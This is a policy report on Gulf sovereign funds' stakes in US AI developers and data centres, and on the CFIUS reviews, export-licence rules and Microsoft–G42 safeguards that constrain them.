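# Gulf Sovereign Investment in Frontier AI and Its Security Conditions

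## The Gulf investors and the US rules they face

Gulf states have become some of the largest outside backers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI models and the companies that build them. Funds from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and on a smaller scale Qatar, own shares in US AI developers and help pay for data centres in the United States. The same governments want large data centres at home, which need advanced chips (AI processors, and servers containing them, that are powerful enough to fall under US export controls). The US government sets conditions on both the money coming in and the chips going out, mainly because US officials fear that technology shared with the Gulf could end up in China.

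This report calls the investors "sovereign vehicles", meaning funds or companies that a state or its ruling family owns, funds or controls. The term has to be this broad because some of the most important investors are not ordinary state funds.

### Abu Dhabi and Sheikh Tahnoon

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, spreads its wealth over several funds. Global SWF, a research firm that tracks sovereign investors, calls the arrangement "complex by design." It says the funds have different mandates and chairmen, while other states in the region keep everything in one institution.

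Of the Gulf investors, Mubadala is the closest to a typical sovereign wealth fund. The government of Abu Dhabi owns all of it. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president of the UAE, chairs it, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs it. Its assets grew 17% to $385 billion in 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets, returns and deployments in 2025*.

G42 is harder to classify because it is partly a state investment, partly a family business and partly a company with American shareholders. It is an AI holding company founded in 2018, and its subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud and computing business. G42 names four investors: Mubadala, Microsoft, the US private equity firm Silver Lake and the Dalio Family Office, which manages hedge fund founder Ray Dalio's money. But its controlling shareholder is its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, and Global SWF places it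 among the companies connected to his conglomerate, Royal Group.

Abu Dhabi launched MGX, the AI investment firm that appears in most of the big deals, in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. It had conceived the firm in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Executives of both partners sit on MGX's board, and the firm aims to do about $10 billion of deals a year, according to Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By the start of July 2026 it had raised around $50 billion for its first fund, against a target of $45 billion, and it wants more than $100 billion under management in total.

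Most accounts call MGX state-owned. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, calls it a private investment firm and reports that its first fund drew investors from North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf. Each label is partly accurate, because one founding partner belongs to the government, the other belongs to a sheikh who is also a senior official, and outsiders now supply part of the capital. For security purposes, who is in charge of MGX matters more than whether it is legally state-owned or private.

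Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, as well as the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another of the emirate's sovereign funds. He has been the UAE's national security adviser since 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023, and he is the brother of the country's president.

These posts blur the line between investor and state. If MGX held shares in an AI developer, it might receive a confidential briefing on the developer's next model. The chairman of an ordinary investment firm would use the briefing mainly to decide whether to buy or sell. MGX's chairman is also responsible for his country's security policy, and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether he keeps what he learns in one job out of the other. Sheikh Tahnoon's roles also overlapped in the spring of 2025, when he negotiated with the Trump administration over chip exports to the UAE. Many of those chips were likely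 to go to his own company, G42.

The overlap between company and state roles can also work in Washington's favour, because a promise from G42's chairman comes close to a promise from the state, which an ordinary chief executive could not give. Holding both roles creates an opportunity for misuse, but the ownership structure does not show whether anyone has misused them.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

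Control is easier to trace in Saudi Arabia because most of it leads back to one fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF, as Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Wealth Fund’s Assets Under Management Jump, Returns Dip* (2025) notes, and uses it to reshape the Saudi economy. In its annual report for 2025, PIF (2026) put its assets at over $900 billion, up from around $530 billion in 2021. Semafor's *PIF’s assets shrink by $10 billion* (2026) reports that they fell from the previous year, the fund's first annual fall of the decade. PIF also opened offices in Beijing and Shanghai during 2025, adding to those in New York, London and Hong Kong, so it evidently does not see investment ties with the United States as a reason to give up those with China.

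PIF set up Humain, the kingdom's AI company, in May 2025 to bring scattered data centre projects together and have one company buy the hardware, according to PIF (2025). Humain also develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model. On 1 November 2026, PIF and Aramco, the state oil company, announced that Aramco had taken 49% of Humain and PIF had kept 51%. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). The sale brought in money without loosening state control, since the Saudi state controls both shareholders. Aramco also has a venture capital arm, Prosperity7, which invests in technology start-ups abroad.

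Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has made similar investments in US AI companies on a smaller scale.

### Why the Gulf wants chips, and why Washington guards them

The number of advanced chips a country can use limits how much AI work it can do. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months, and running the finished model for users also requires chips every day. US companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the best chips. A government with enough chips within its borders can train models in its own language, run them for its ministries and armed forces, and rent out the spare capacity. A government without enough chips has to accept what foreign suppliers offer and the terms they set.

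Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, matter for a different reason. Anyone who copies them has the model. A thief or a rival state could use it without paying for the training, run it where its developer can't monitor it, and remove its safety restrictions. Weights are also files, so someone can take a copy out of a building and leave the original in place.

The Gulf states' economic motive is to secure income after oil. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX secures $50B for AI investments* links MGX's fundraising to Abu Dhabi's wish to diversify its economy. PIF's domestic companies serve the same purpose in Saudi Arabia, where they produced 11% of non-oil output in 2025. Cheap energy helps both countries enter the AI industry, because electricity is a large part of the cost of running a data centre. The Gulf has gas, sunshine and empty land, and its states can sell computing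 power as a way to export energy without depending on the oil price. Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and wants to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI.

Both countries also want international standing. Neither can expect to match the United States or China in designing chips or building the best models, but each can make itself hard to do without by offering capital and sites with spare electricity. That would give it more room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing.

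It is less certain whether the investments will be profitable. Nearly a decade ago, financial analysts criticized Gulf funds for backing speculative Silicon Valley ventures instead of infrastructure or property, and according to Fortune (2026), some of that criticism was deserved. But a fund that is also buying influence and access to technology may accept a lower return than a pension fund would. US reviewers have reason to consider this when a Gulf investor describes its interest as purely financial.

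### Three kinds of deal

Gulf investment in US companies, US investment in Gulf companies, and shipments of US chips to data centres in the Gulf carry different risks, but news reports often fail to distinguish them.

When the Gulf investor MGX buys shares in a US company such as Anthropic, the risk is that it gains influence and inside information. Shareholders do not normally get source code or model weights, but they may get financial reports, technical briefings, or a board seat, depending on what they negotiate. An investor can also have influence without any formal right. AI developers repeatedly need to raise enormous sums, and a company that hopes to get another few billion dollars from an investor has a reason not to displease it.

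In 2024 Microsoft invested in the Gulf, buying a stake in G42 for $1.5 billion. A deal like this gives the Gulf partner no foothold in the US company, but it can transfer know-how abroad, because engineers from both companies work together and the Gulf partner learns how a leading cloud company builds and runs its systems. Fortune (2024) reported that G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud and that the two companies would build digital infrastructure in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. US investors have also gained seats on G42's board. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, holds one, and Egon Durban of Silver Lake holds another, which Silver Lake announced together with its own investment.

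Shipping chips to the Gulf puts the hardware under another country's jurisdiction. The best-known danger is diversion, in which controlled technology reaches a user or destination that the exporting government has not allowed. For example, servers shipped to Abu Dhabi might be sent on to China. The chips do not have to move, however, because remote access lets a user in one country compute on hardware in another. A Chinese company could rent time on a Gulf data centre and train a model there. Chip deals can also expose model weights. A US developer that serves its model from a Gulf data centre has to put a copy of the weights on the machines there, and the security of that copy depends partly on the people who run the facility.

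These deals are easy to confuse because governments bargain over them together. The UAE offered large investments in the United States while it was asking for chips, and it has agreed to match data centre capacity at home with spending on capacity in America. A single figure can also cover more than one kind of deal. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* refers to a "US$15.2 billion strategic investment" by Microsoft. Most of that sum is Microsoft's own spending on data centres and operations in the UAE over several years, and a tenth is its stake in G42.

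### What CFIUS and export licences cover

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments in US companies, including those from the Gulf, for risks to national security. It is made up of government departments and led by the Treasury. It can clear a deal, insist on conditions, or advise the president to block it.

CFIUS used to review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of a US business. A 2018 law extended its reach to smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology if the investor also gets a board seat or observer rights, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. An investor with none of these rights may fall outside the committee's reach even if it has paid billions. A sovereign investor that wants to close a deal quickly therefore has a reason to ask for fewer rights.

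An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send controlled goods or technology from the United States to a given recipient. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS can refuse the licence, or grant it with conditions on where the chips stay, who may use them and what the recipient has to report. The item remains under US jurisdiction after delivery, so a company in Abu Dhabi may also need permission to resell a controlled server to another country or transfer it to another local firm.

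Licence exceptions also let an exporter ship certain items to certain destinations without a separate application, provided the shipment meets the terms. The Entity List imposes tighter restrictions on organisations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy interests. Extra licence requirements apply to these organisations, and most licence exceptions do not (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

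Neither CFIUS review nor export controls are well suited to US investment in a Gulf company. CFIUS has no jurisdiction because nobody is buying a US business, and export controls cover only the controlled technology transferred as part of the deal. Washington screens some American investment abroad, but it designed that programme with China in mind. When Microsoft invested in G42, the two companies wrote many of the safeguards into a binding agreement with each other, in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

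In the summer of 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most generous access to export licence exceptions. BIS cited the UAE's status as a major US defence partner and its commitments to protect sensitive technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule makes more exceptions available, on conditions, but treats advanced chips separately. It corrects some press reports that the UAE could now buy advanced hardware without a licence. Among commercial firms in the UAE, only an "approved entity" named in the rule can receive advanced chips licence-free.

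The entities approved so far are G42 and Core42. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts first. The rule applies only to the UAE, so Humain did not benefit from it.

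## What Gulf funds own in US AI companies, and the limits on their rights

Gulf funds own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026. They mostly bought these shares in funding rounds, in which a private company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed valuation. Companies announce the size of a round and name the larger investors but seldom say how much each one paid, so most of the sums in the table are totals for the whole round.

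### The main holdings

| Date | Gulf investor | US company or project | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mubadala, through a subsidiary | Anthropic | $500 million of non-voting shares, bought from the bankrupt exchange FTX |
| October 2024 | MGX | OpenAI | Part of a $6.6 billion round at a $157 billion valuation |
| December 2024 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | Part of a $6 billion round |
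| January 2025 | MGX | Stargate | One of four initial equity funders |
| September 2025 | Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Part of a $13 billion round at $183 billion |
| October 2025 | MGX | OpenAI | One of several buyers of $6.6 billion of existing shares at $500 billion |
| October 2025 | MGX, with US partners | Aligned Data Centers | Agreement to buy the whole company for about $40 billion |
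| November 2025 | Humain | Luma AI, which makes video models | Lead investor in a $900 million round |
| January 2026 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | Part of a $20 billion round |
| Early 2026 | Humain | xAI | $3 billion in the same round, now SpaceX shares |
| February 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | Part of a $30 billion round at $380 billion |
| May 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | Part of a $65 billion round at $965 billion |

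Only two stakes in leading AI developers have both a named Gulf investor and a public price. Mubadala's figure came out in bankruptcy court, and Humain published its own. For the other stakes, only the investors' names are public. Fortune (2026) lists sovereign funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers, and The National (2026) reports that MGX joined both of the company's 2026 rounds, but neither gives an amount. Those rounds raised a total of $95 billion, almost twice the size of MGX's first fund, so the total is a poor guide to how much Gulf money went in.

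SpaceX took over xAI by exchanging shares, which turned Gulf investors' stakes in xAI into stakes in SpaceX. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Humain announced that its $3 billion investment had made it a "significant minority shareholder" and that its xAI holding had become SpaceX shares. At the merger valuations, $3 billion is about a quarter of 1% of the combined company. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority received SpaceX shares if they still held their xAI shares. Saudi money had also reached xAI in 2024 through Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, which is about 17% owned by PIF.

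The merger gave funds that had backed an AI developer tiny stakes in SpaceX, which launches US military and intelligence satellites. According to The National, SpaceX was preparing to list on Nasdaq in June 2026 at a target valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion. A listing would let the funds sell their stakes if they or the US government became uncomfortable with the investment.

MGX also invests in infrastructure, which is a different kind of asset. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture with the stated aim of spending $500 billion over four years on US data centres for OpenAI. Its initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, which left MGX as a source of capital. The $500 billion was a target for the whole venture, and most of it was to come from borrowing and from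 investors who had not yet signed up, so what MGX has paid cannot be inferred from it.

When the buyers of Aligned announced the deal, the company had about 50 data centre campuses in the United States and Latin America, with more than 5 gigawatts of capacity running or planned. MGX is one of the three buyers and a founder of another, the AI Infrastructure Partnership, an investment group it set up with Microsoft and the US asset manager BlackRock. The third buyer is BlackRock's infrastructure arm.

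Unlike a shareholder in a lab, the owner of a data centre controls the building, the power supply and the list of people who may enter. A large tenant normally owns the servers and runs its own security inside, so owning the site would not give MGX the tenant's model weights. It could give MGX a say over who works around the machines, which a US reviewer can set conditions on. The site also stays under US law, unlike a campus in Abu Dhabi.

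### Outside money in MGX's fund

MGX's first fund totals $49 billion, according to Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that the contributors were regional sovereign funds, pension funds from around the world and large institutional investors, and that Abu Dhabi had never before relied on outsiders at this scale for a fund.

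The outside investors should make MGX behave a little more like an ordinary asset manager. A pension fund wants a return and will not invest in a second fund if the first sacrificed profit for Emirati foreign policy. But investors in such a fund usually have no say in individual deals, and Sheikh Tahnoon still chairs MGX, which makes them.

The change also makes it harder to tell whose money is in a US company. When Mubadala buys shares, the buyer is the government of Abu Dhabi, but part of the money in MGX's fund belongs to institutions not named in either account. CFIUS can ask for the list of investors in confidence, but the public cannot, and neither can competitors or most members of Congress.

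### What the shares allow an investor to do

Anthropic's structure gives outside shareholders very little power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. They would win such a vote even if every outside shareholder opposed them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. A Gulf fund with 1% of the ordinary voting shares would have about 0.5% of the general vote and no vote on most of the directors.

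In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, similarly expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. He adds that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Outside investors have little role in either case.

Anthropic's listing did little to clarify how much of the company Gulf funds own. US securities rules require a company going public to name anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $48 billion, nearly the size of MGX's entire first fund. A Gulf fund that first bought in 2025 or 2026 could hold billions of dollars in shares and still be far below the threshold.

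OpenAI's outside investors are in a comparable position, because its non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company in which MGX holds shares. MGX has more formal power at TikTok's US business, where one of its executives sits on the seven-member board. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats that is highly critical of the administration's dealings with the UAE, notes that MGX took 15% of the business in January 2026. TikTok is not a frontier lab, but the case shows that MGX will take a board seat when one is offered and the US government does not object.

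Information rights are harder to observe because investors and companies keep the contracts private. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) gives some idea of what large shareholders in the chipmaker typically get. The company's biggest investors could demand that it register their shares for public sale, had rights over share sales by certain other holders, and had agreed among themselves how to vote for directors. The voting agreement was to lapse when the company listed. Rights like these protect an investor's money and its chance to sell.

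A fund that wants technology is more likely to get it by negotiating a commercial deal alongside the shares. Humain said its xAI investment built on a plan for the two companies to develop 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. The shares gave Humain a very small stake in xAI, while the data centre would put advanced chips in the kingdom and give Saudi engineers experience running them. A review limited to the rights attached to the shares would miss most of what Humain stood to gain.

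### How Anthropic came to take Gulf money

Anthropic's relations with Gulf investors began with the sale of a stake held by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022, and its administrators later sold the stake, about 8% of the company, to repay creditors. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, but that its founders did not plan to object to Mubadala. A Mubadala subsidiary was the largest buyer in the first sale, taking $500 million of the $884 million of shares sold.

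That first sale covered about two-thirds of FTX's stake, so the Abu Dhabi purchase came to roughly 3% of Anthropic at the time. Later funding rounds have diluted that stake, and Mubadala may have sold some or all of the shares. If it still owned 1% of the company in May 2026, that holding was worth nearly $10 billion. The most valuable Gulf stake in Anthropic may therefore have come from a bankruptcy sale more than a year before the company decided to seek Gulf investment.

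In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and called it a real downside, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it very hard to stay at the frontier without access to that capital.

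Amodei had opposed building very large AI data centres in the Gulf because authoritarian governments could use the hardware to gain military power or leverage over democracies, but he argued that a purely financial investment gave them no such capability. He also saw that the hope of further funding would give investors some soft power over the company, and he worried that the largest sums would come with requests for more than a financial stake. He therefore planned to raise as much as Anthropic could without agreeing to such requests.

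The distinction is defensible, but it relies on the company staying firm in the future, and a company is under most pressure to give way when it is short of money. The Qatar Investment Authority invested within two months of the memo, and MGX invested in February 2026 and again in May. Anthropic's funding announcements named the investors and gave the valuation, but they do not show whether any investor asked for more than shares.

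Anthropic's finances have since become much stronger. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion at the time of the filing, and the Associated Press put its November 2026 share offering at about $81 billion. A company with that much cash can risk offending MGX. But Mowshowitz also estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and he expects it to need more. Gulf investors probably have less influence over Anthropic now than Amodei feared in 2025, though a long fall in the share price could restore some of it.

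### Rain AI and the forced sale

The US government can also force a Gulf investor to sell its stake. Rain AI was a Californian start-up that designed chips modelled loosely on the brain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early backer. Prosperity7, Aramco's venture capital arm, led a $25 million funding round for the company in 2022. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. An American investment firm bought them.

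CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the reason can only be inferred. Advanced chip design is the kind of technology Congress had in mind when it extended the committee's reach to minority stakes, and the lead investor in a small round often gets a board seat or close contact with management. Prosperity7 contributed only part of Rain's $25 million round, far less than the investments in the table above, but it may have had more access to Rain's technology than Humain got to xAI's for $3 billion.

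The sale also came more than a year after the investment. CFIUS can review a deal that the parties completed without notifying it and can require the foreign investor to sell. An investor that skips a filing therefore risks losing the stake later, perhaps at a bad price. That risk helps explain why G42 gave up its voting rights when it faced its own review.

### Cerebras, its investor and its customer

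Cerebras Systems makes unusually large AI chips, each cut from a whole silicon wafer, and sells them as a faster alternative to Nvidia's. A G42 affiliate bought 1% of the company for $40 million in 2021, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported that G42 later agreed to buy another 22.9 million shares for $335 million. That is just under $15 a share, in line with what other investors paid in 2024. The new purchase would have been about 11% of the shares outstanding in March 2026, roughly equal to the stake of Fidelity, then the largest shareholder.

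G42 was even more important to Cerebras as a customer. It accounted for 85% of the company's revenue in 2024.

Cerebras applied to list its shares in September 2024, with an expected offering of about $800 million. By then CFIUS was reviewing a planned purchase of Cerebras shares by G42, an Emirati company. CFIUS was concerned about G42's past ties with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, even though G42 had promised to cut them. Cerebras and G42 changed the agreement so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. EnterpriseAM reports that they then argued that the purchase no longer required a review and that they could withdraw their notice.

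Their legal argument had some merit, since CFIUS can review a small stake only if it comes with certain rights. Non-voting shares limit G42's influence as a shareholder, but they don't limit what it might learn as the buyer of most of Cerebras's machines, since customers who buy on that scale usually work closely with a supplier's engineers.

CFIUS did not clear the investment until 31 March 2025. Senate Banking Democrats count the clearance among ten decisions that favoured the UAE after Sheikh Tahnoon bought a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The timing suggests that the purchase may have influenced the clearance, but G42's agreement to give up its votes could also explain it. G42 agreed to this before Trump won the election, and it removed much of the case for blocking the deal. CFIUS does not publish its reasoning, so the public evidence does not show which mattered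 more.

After clearance, Cerebras raised $1.1 billion privately and then, on 3 October 2025, withdrew its application to go public, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). By December, when the company was preparing to apply again, it no longer listed G42 as an investor. Semafor, citing Reuters, attributed the earlier delays to the G42 connection.

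Leaving was probably expensive for G42. In May 2026 Cerebras proposed to sell its shares to the public at $115 to $125 each. At the middle of that range, the shares G42 had agreed to buy for $335 million before the deal was cancelled would have been worth about $2.7 billion. Cerebras also reported a $363 million gain in 2025 from the end of a forward contract (a promise to sell shares later at a fixed price), which Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* connects with G42. Cerebras made a net profit of $238 million that year and would have made a loss without the gain. Whether it compensated G42 in some other way is not public.

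Cerebras still depended on Abu Dhabi for most of its revenue after G42 gave up its shares. G42 supplied 24% of the company's revenue in 2025, down from 85% in 2024, but another 62% came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, an Abu Dhabi institution that Futurum Group describes as related to G42. Together they supplied 86%. The university also owed 78% of what customers had yet to pay Cerebras at the end of 2025.

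If the concern was that an Emirati company could put pressure on the US chipmaker Cerebras, the CFIUS review addressed the company's shareholding, which gave it less leverage than its purchases did. A shareholder with 11% and no vote has little influence, but a customer that buys most of a company's output can put pressure on it by delaying an order. CFIUS has no authority over ordinary sales. The Commerce Department can refuse a licence to export the chips, but export licensing does not make a supplier less dependent on its customer. Cerebras became less dependent when it gained a larger customer, OpenAI, which agreed in December 2025 to buy computing capacity in a deal worth more than $20 billion.

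Abu Dhabi may still have a stake in Cerebras. The May 2026 filing does not list G42 among holders of more than 5%, but G42 could have a smaller stake that the filing would not show. The filing does list funds run by Alpha Wave, a New York investment firm, which together held 6.5%. The largest of these funds held just over 4% of Cerebras, and its general partner is a joint venture between Alpha Wave and Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Lunate's majority owner is Chimera Investment, part of Sheikh Tahnoon's Royal Group.

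This connection is much weaker than direct ownership by G42. Cerebras said that Alpha Wave's American chairman may be considered to control how the group votes its shares. Still, a reviewer who checked only for G42's name would miss that another company in the same sheikh's business empire was connected to one of Cerebras's largest shareholders.

### The "Known Investor" fast track

Gulf governments want faster reviews of this kind. In February 2025 President Trump called for a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they kept a verifiable distance from US adversaries. The Treasury announced a pilot of its Known Investor Program on 8 May 2025, five weeks after the Cerebras clearance. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say that the UAE had lobbied for faster reviews and that Emirati officials welcomed the announcement.

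The program is meant to let frequent investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they propose a deal. The committee would then already know who owns the fund and how it makes decisions, and could concentrate on the US company and its technology. Joining does not guarantee approval, and participants still have to file each transaction.

The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) proposed fifteen entry tests. An investor would need to have submitted at least three transactions to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to file another within twelve months. A serious misstatement to CFIUS in the past five years, or a breach of conditions it had imposed, would disqualify the investor. Most of the other tests concern "adversary countries", which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

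An investor would be excluded if an adversary government, or a company on one of several US restricted lists, held more than 10% of it or could appoint one of its directors. It would also be excluded if any director or officer was a national of an adversary country or mainly based in one, or if more than half its employees worked in one. PIF's offices in Beijing and Shanghai would not put it over the employee limit, but a single officer mainly based in either city would exclude it.

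The rules on equipment could be the hardest for Gulf investors to meet. An applicant could not knowingly use components or infrastructure from a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, such as Huawei, or build them into products for others. The proposal sets no minimum quantity, so on a literal reading, knowingly using a single Huawei router would disqualify an applicant. Huawei has supplied telecoms networks across the Gulf for years, so even an investor with no wish to help China might need to replace a lot of hardware to qualify.

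An investor may also be able to avoid these tests, because it chooses which of its related entities to enter and can enter itself alone. The checks on restricted lists and headquarters location also apply to a parent company, but the equipment tests cover only the entities entered. MGX could therefore try to qualify without entering G42, although G42 helped to found it and has the same chairman. Whether that worked would depend on how CFIUS treated the relationship between them.

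The fifteen tests cover who owns the investor, who runs it, where it operates and what equipment it uses, but not whether it owns shares in Chinese companies. The detailed questionnaire that follows would also cover everyone with more than a 5% interest in the investor, its relations with foreign governments and the rights of the outside investors in its funds. MGX could therefore have to identify to CFIUS some of the institutions behind the $49 billion.

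The practical benefit to a Gulf fund may be modest. The Treasury Department reports that CFIUS has approved more than 90% of the transactions it reviewed over the past five years, about 70% of them in the first phase, which lasts 30 or 45 days. Delays mainly affect difficult cases, and a Gulf fund's purchase of shares in an AI or chip company is likely to be one. The law firm Pillsbury expects the main beneficiaries to be frequent filers from countries that CFIUS already regards as low-risk.

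The public comment period closed on 18 March 2026. At the end of July the programme was still a pilot, and CFIUS promised more information as the pilot progressed. CFIUS describes the participants as a sample of its most frequent filers from different countries but has not named them, so it is not known whether any Gulf fund is among them. The programme does not change CFIUS's jurisdiction or the legal steps of a review, and CFIUS could still order a participant to sell a stake, as it reportedly did with Prosperity7.

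## The Microsoft–G42 agreement

CFIUS had no authority over Microsoft's purchase of shares in G42, so the US government had to rely on other safeguards, most of which are in a private contract between the two companies. Neither company has published the contract.

### How the deal came about

G42 began talking to Microsoft at the end of 2022. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, has said the company wanted to replace its underlying technology, according to Tsai and Chen in *UAE's G42 chooses US over China for Nvidia chips*.

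The US government became involved in 2023, when White House national security aides met with technology executives to ask how to encourage deals that would tie foreign companies more closely to the United States, especially companies that China was also courting. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* traces the agreement to those meetings and calls the deal "largely orchestrated" by the Biden administration.

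In the summer of 2023, staff of the Bureau of Industry and Security also pressured the Emirati side to choose between the United States and China, according to Tsai and Chen, who draw on Bloomberg's reporting. G42 risked US sanctions if it kept its Chinese partners, but could expect American technology, including Nvidia chips, if it dropped them.

In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied it with servers and other data centre equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times, in remarks that Fortune reprinted. He added that G42's Chinese partners were not leaders in AI anyway.

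The announcement did not satisfy Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House select committee on China. In January 2024 he wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about G42's Chinese connections, and his committee urged her department to consider trade restrictions. Raimondo instead backed a deal, and she travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security terms for it and other partnerships. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the agreement in Abu Dhabi in April 2024, after about a year of negotiations that included US and UAE officials.

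"Largely orchestrated" may overstate Washington's role. By Al Kaissi's account, the companies were talking months before anyone told the UAE to choose, and Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in a wealthy customer that wanted to rebuild its computing systems. The threat of sanctions and the prospect of Nvidia chips probably affected the terms of the deal more than the decision to make one, because they gave G42 a reason to accept conditions that ordinary cloud contracts don't contain.

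In June 2024, White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the deal a "positive development" because it offered Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). He said the United States wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence.

The agreement may have helped Washington hold G42 to its promise to drop Huawei, even though G42 made that promise four months before Microsoft invested. G42 was already negotiating with Microsoft at the time and might have let the promise lapse if the talks had failed. This does not establish whether G42 has in fact cut its Chinese ties.

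Governments rarely get this involved in a private investment. In *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*, Nover reports that Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the closest parallel was the first Trump administration's attempt to hand part of TikTok to the US software company Oracle. Serfaty expected Washington to treat AI more and more like defence technology.

### What each company got

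Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat, which Smith took. Microsoft's announcement does not give the size of the stake, so outsiders cannot work out the deal's valuation of G42. The board seat lets Microsoft see inside G42, but a director normally owes loyalty to the company whose board he sits on, so Smith also has a duty to help G42 do well.

G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It also brought customers to Azure, including the UAE's largest bank, First Abu Dhabi Bank, which was to move its own data centre there and use software from Core42 to keep its data under Emirati rules.

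In return, Microsoft let G42 use computing power in Microsoft's data centre in the UAE and sell Microsoft services that run on powerful AI chips. This was valuable because nobody could sell G42 such chips in the UAE without an export licence. Renting let G42 use the chips while Microsoft kept them.

The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund to improve AI skills among developers in the UAE and the wider region, without saying who would pay for it. Microsoft would run some AI applications in G42's data centres as part of their joint expansion abroad. The first project, in Kenya, came five weeks after the investment, and Microsoft executives mentioned Turkey and Egypt as possible later markets. The safeguards would have to cover more buildings and staff with each new country.

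### The clauses of the assurance agreement

The contract is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Most of what is public about it comes from three sources: the New York Times article published when the companies announced the deal; Nellis's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad*, which reports May 2024 interviews with Smith and other Microsoft executives; and a post by Smith that Microsoft published in November 2025.

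| Subject | What is public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese equipment | G42 must stop using Huawei telecoms equipment and strip Chinese gear out of its operations | Press; US officials also said G42 had agreed to pull out Huawei technology |
| Other governments and militaries | G42 must ask permission before sharing technology with them | Press |
| Surveillance | G42 may not use the technology for it | Press |
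| Audits | Microsoft may audit how G42 uses its technology | Press |
| Customers | G42 must check who is using Microsoft's technology | Microsoft |
| Chinese firms | G42 may not let them train AI models with it | Microsoft |
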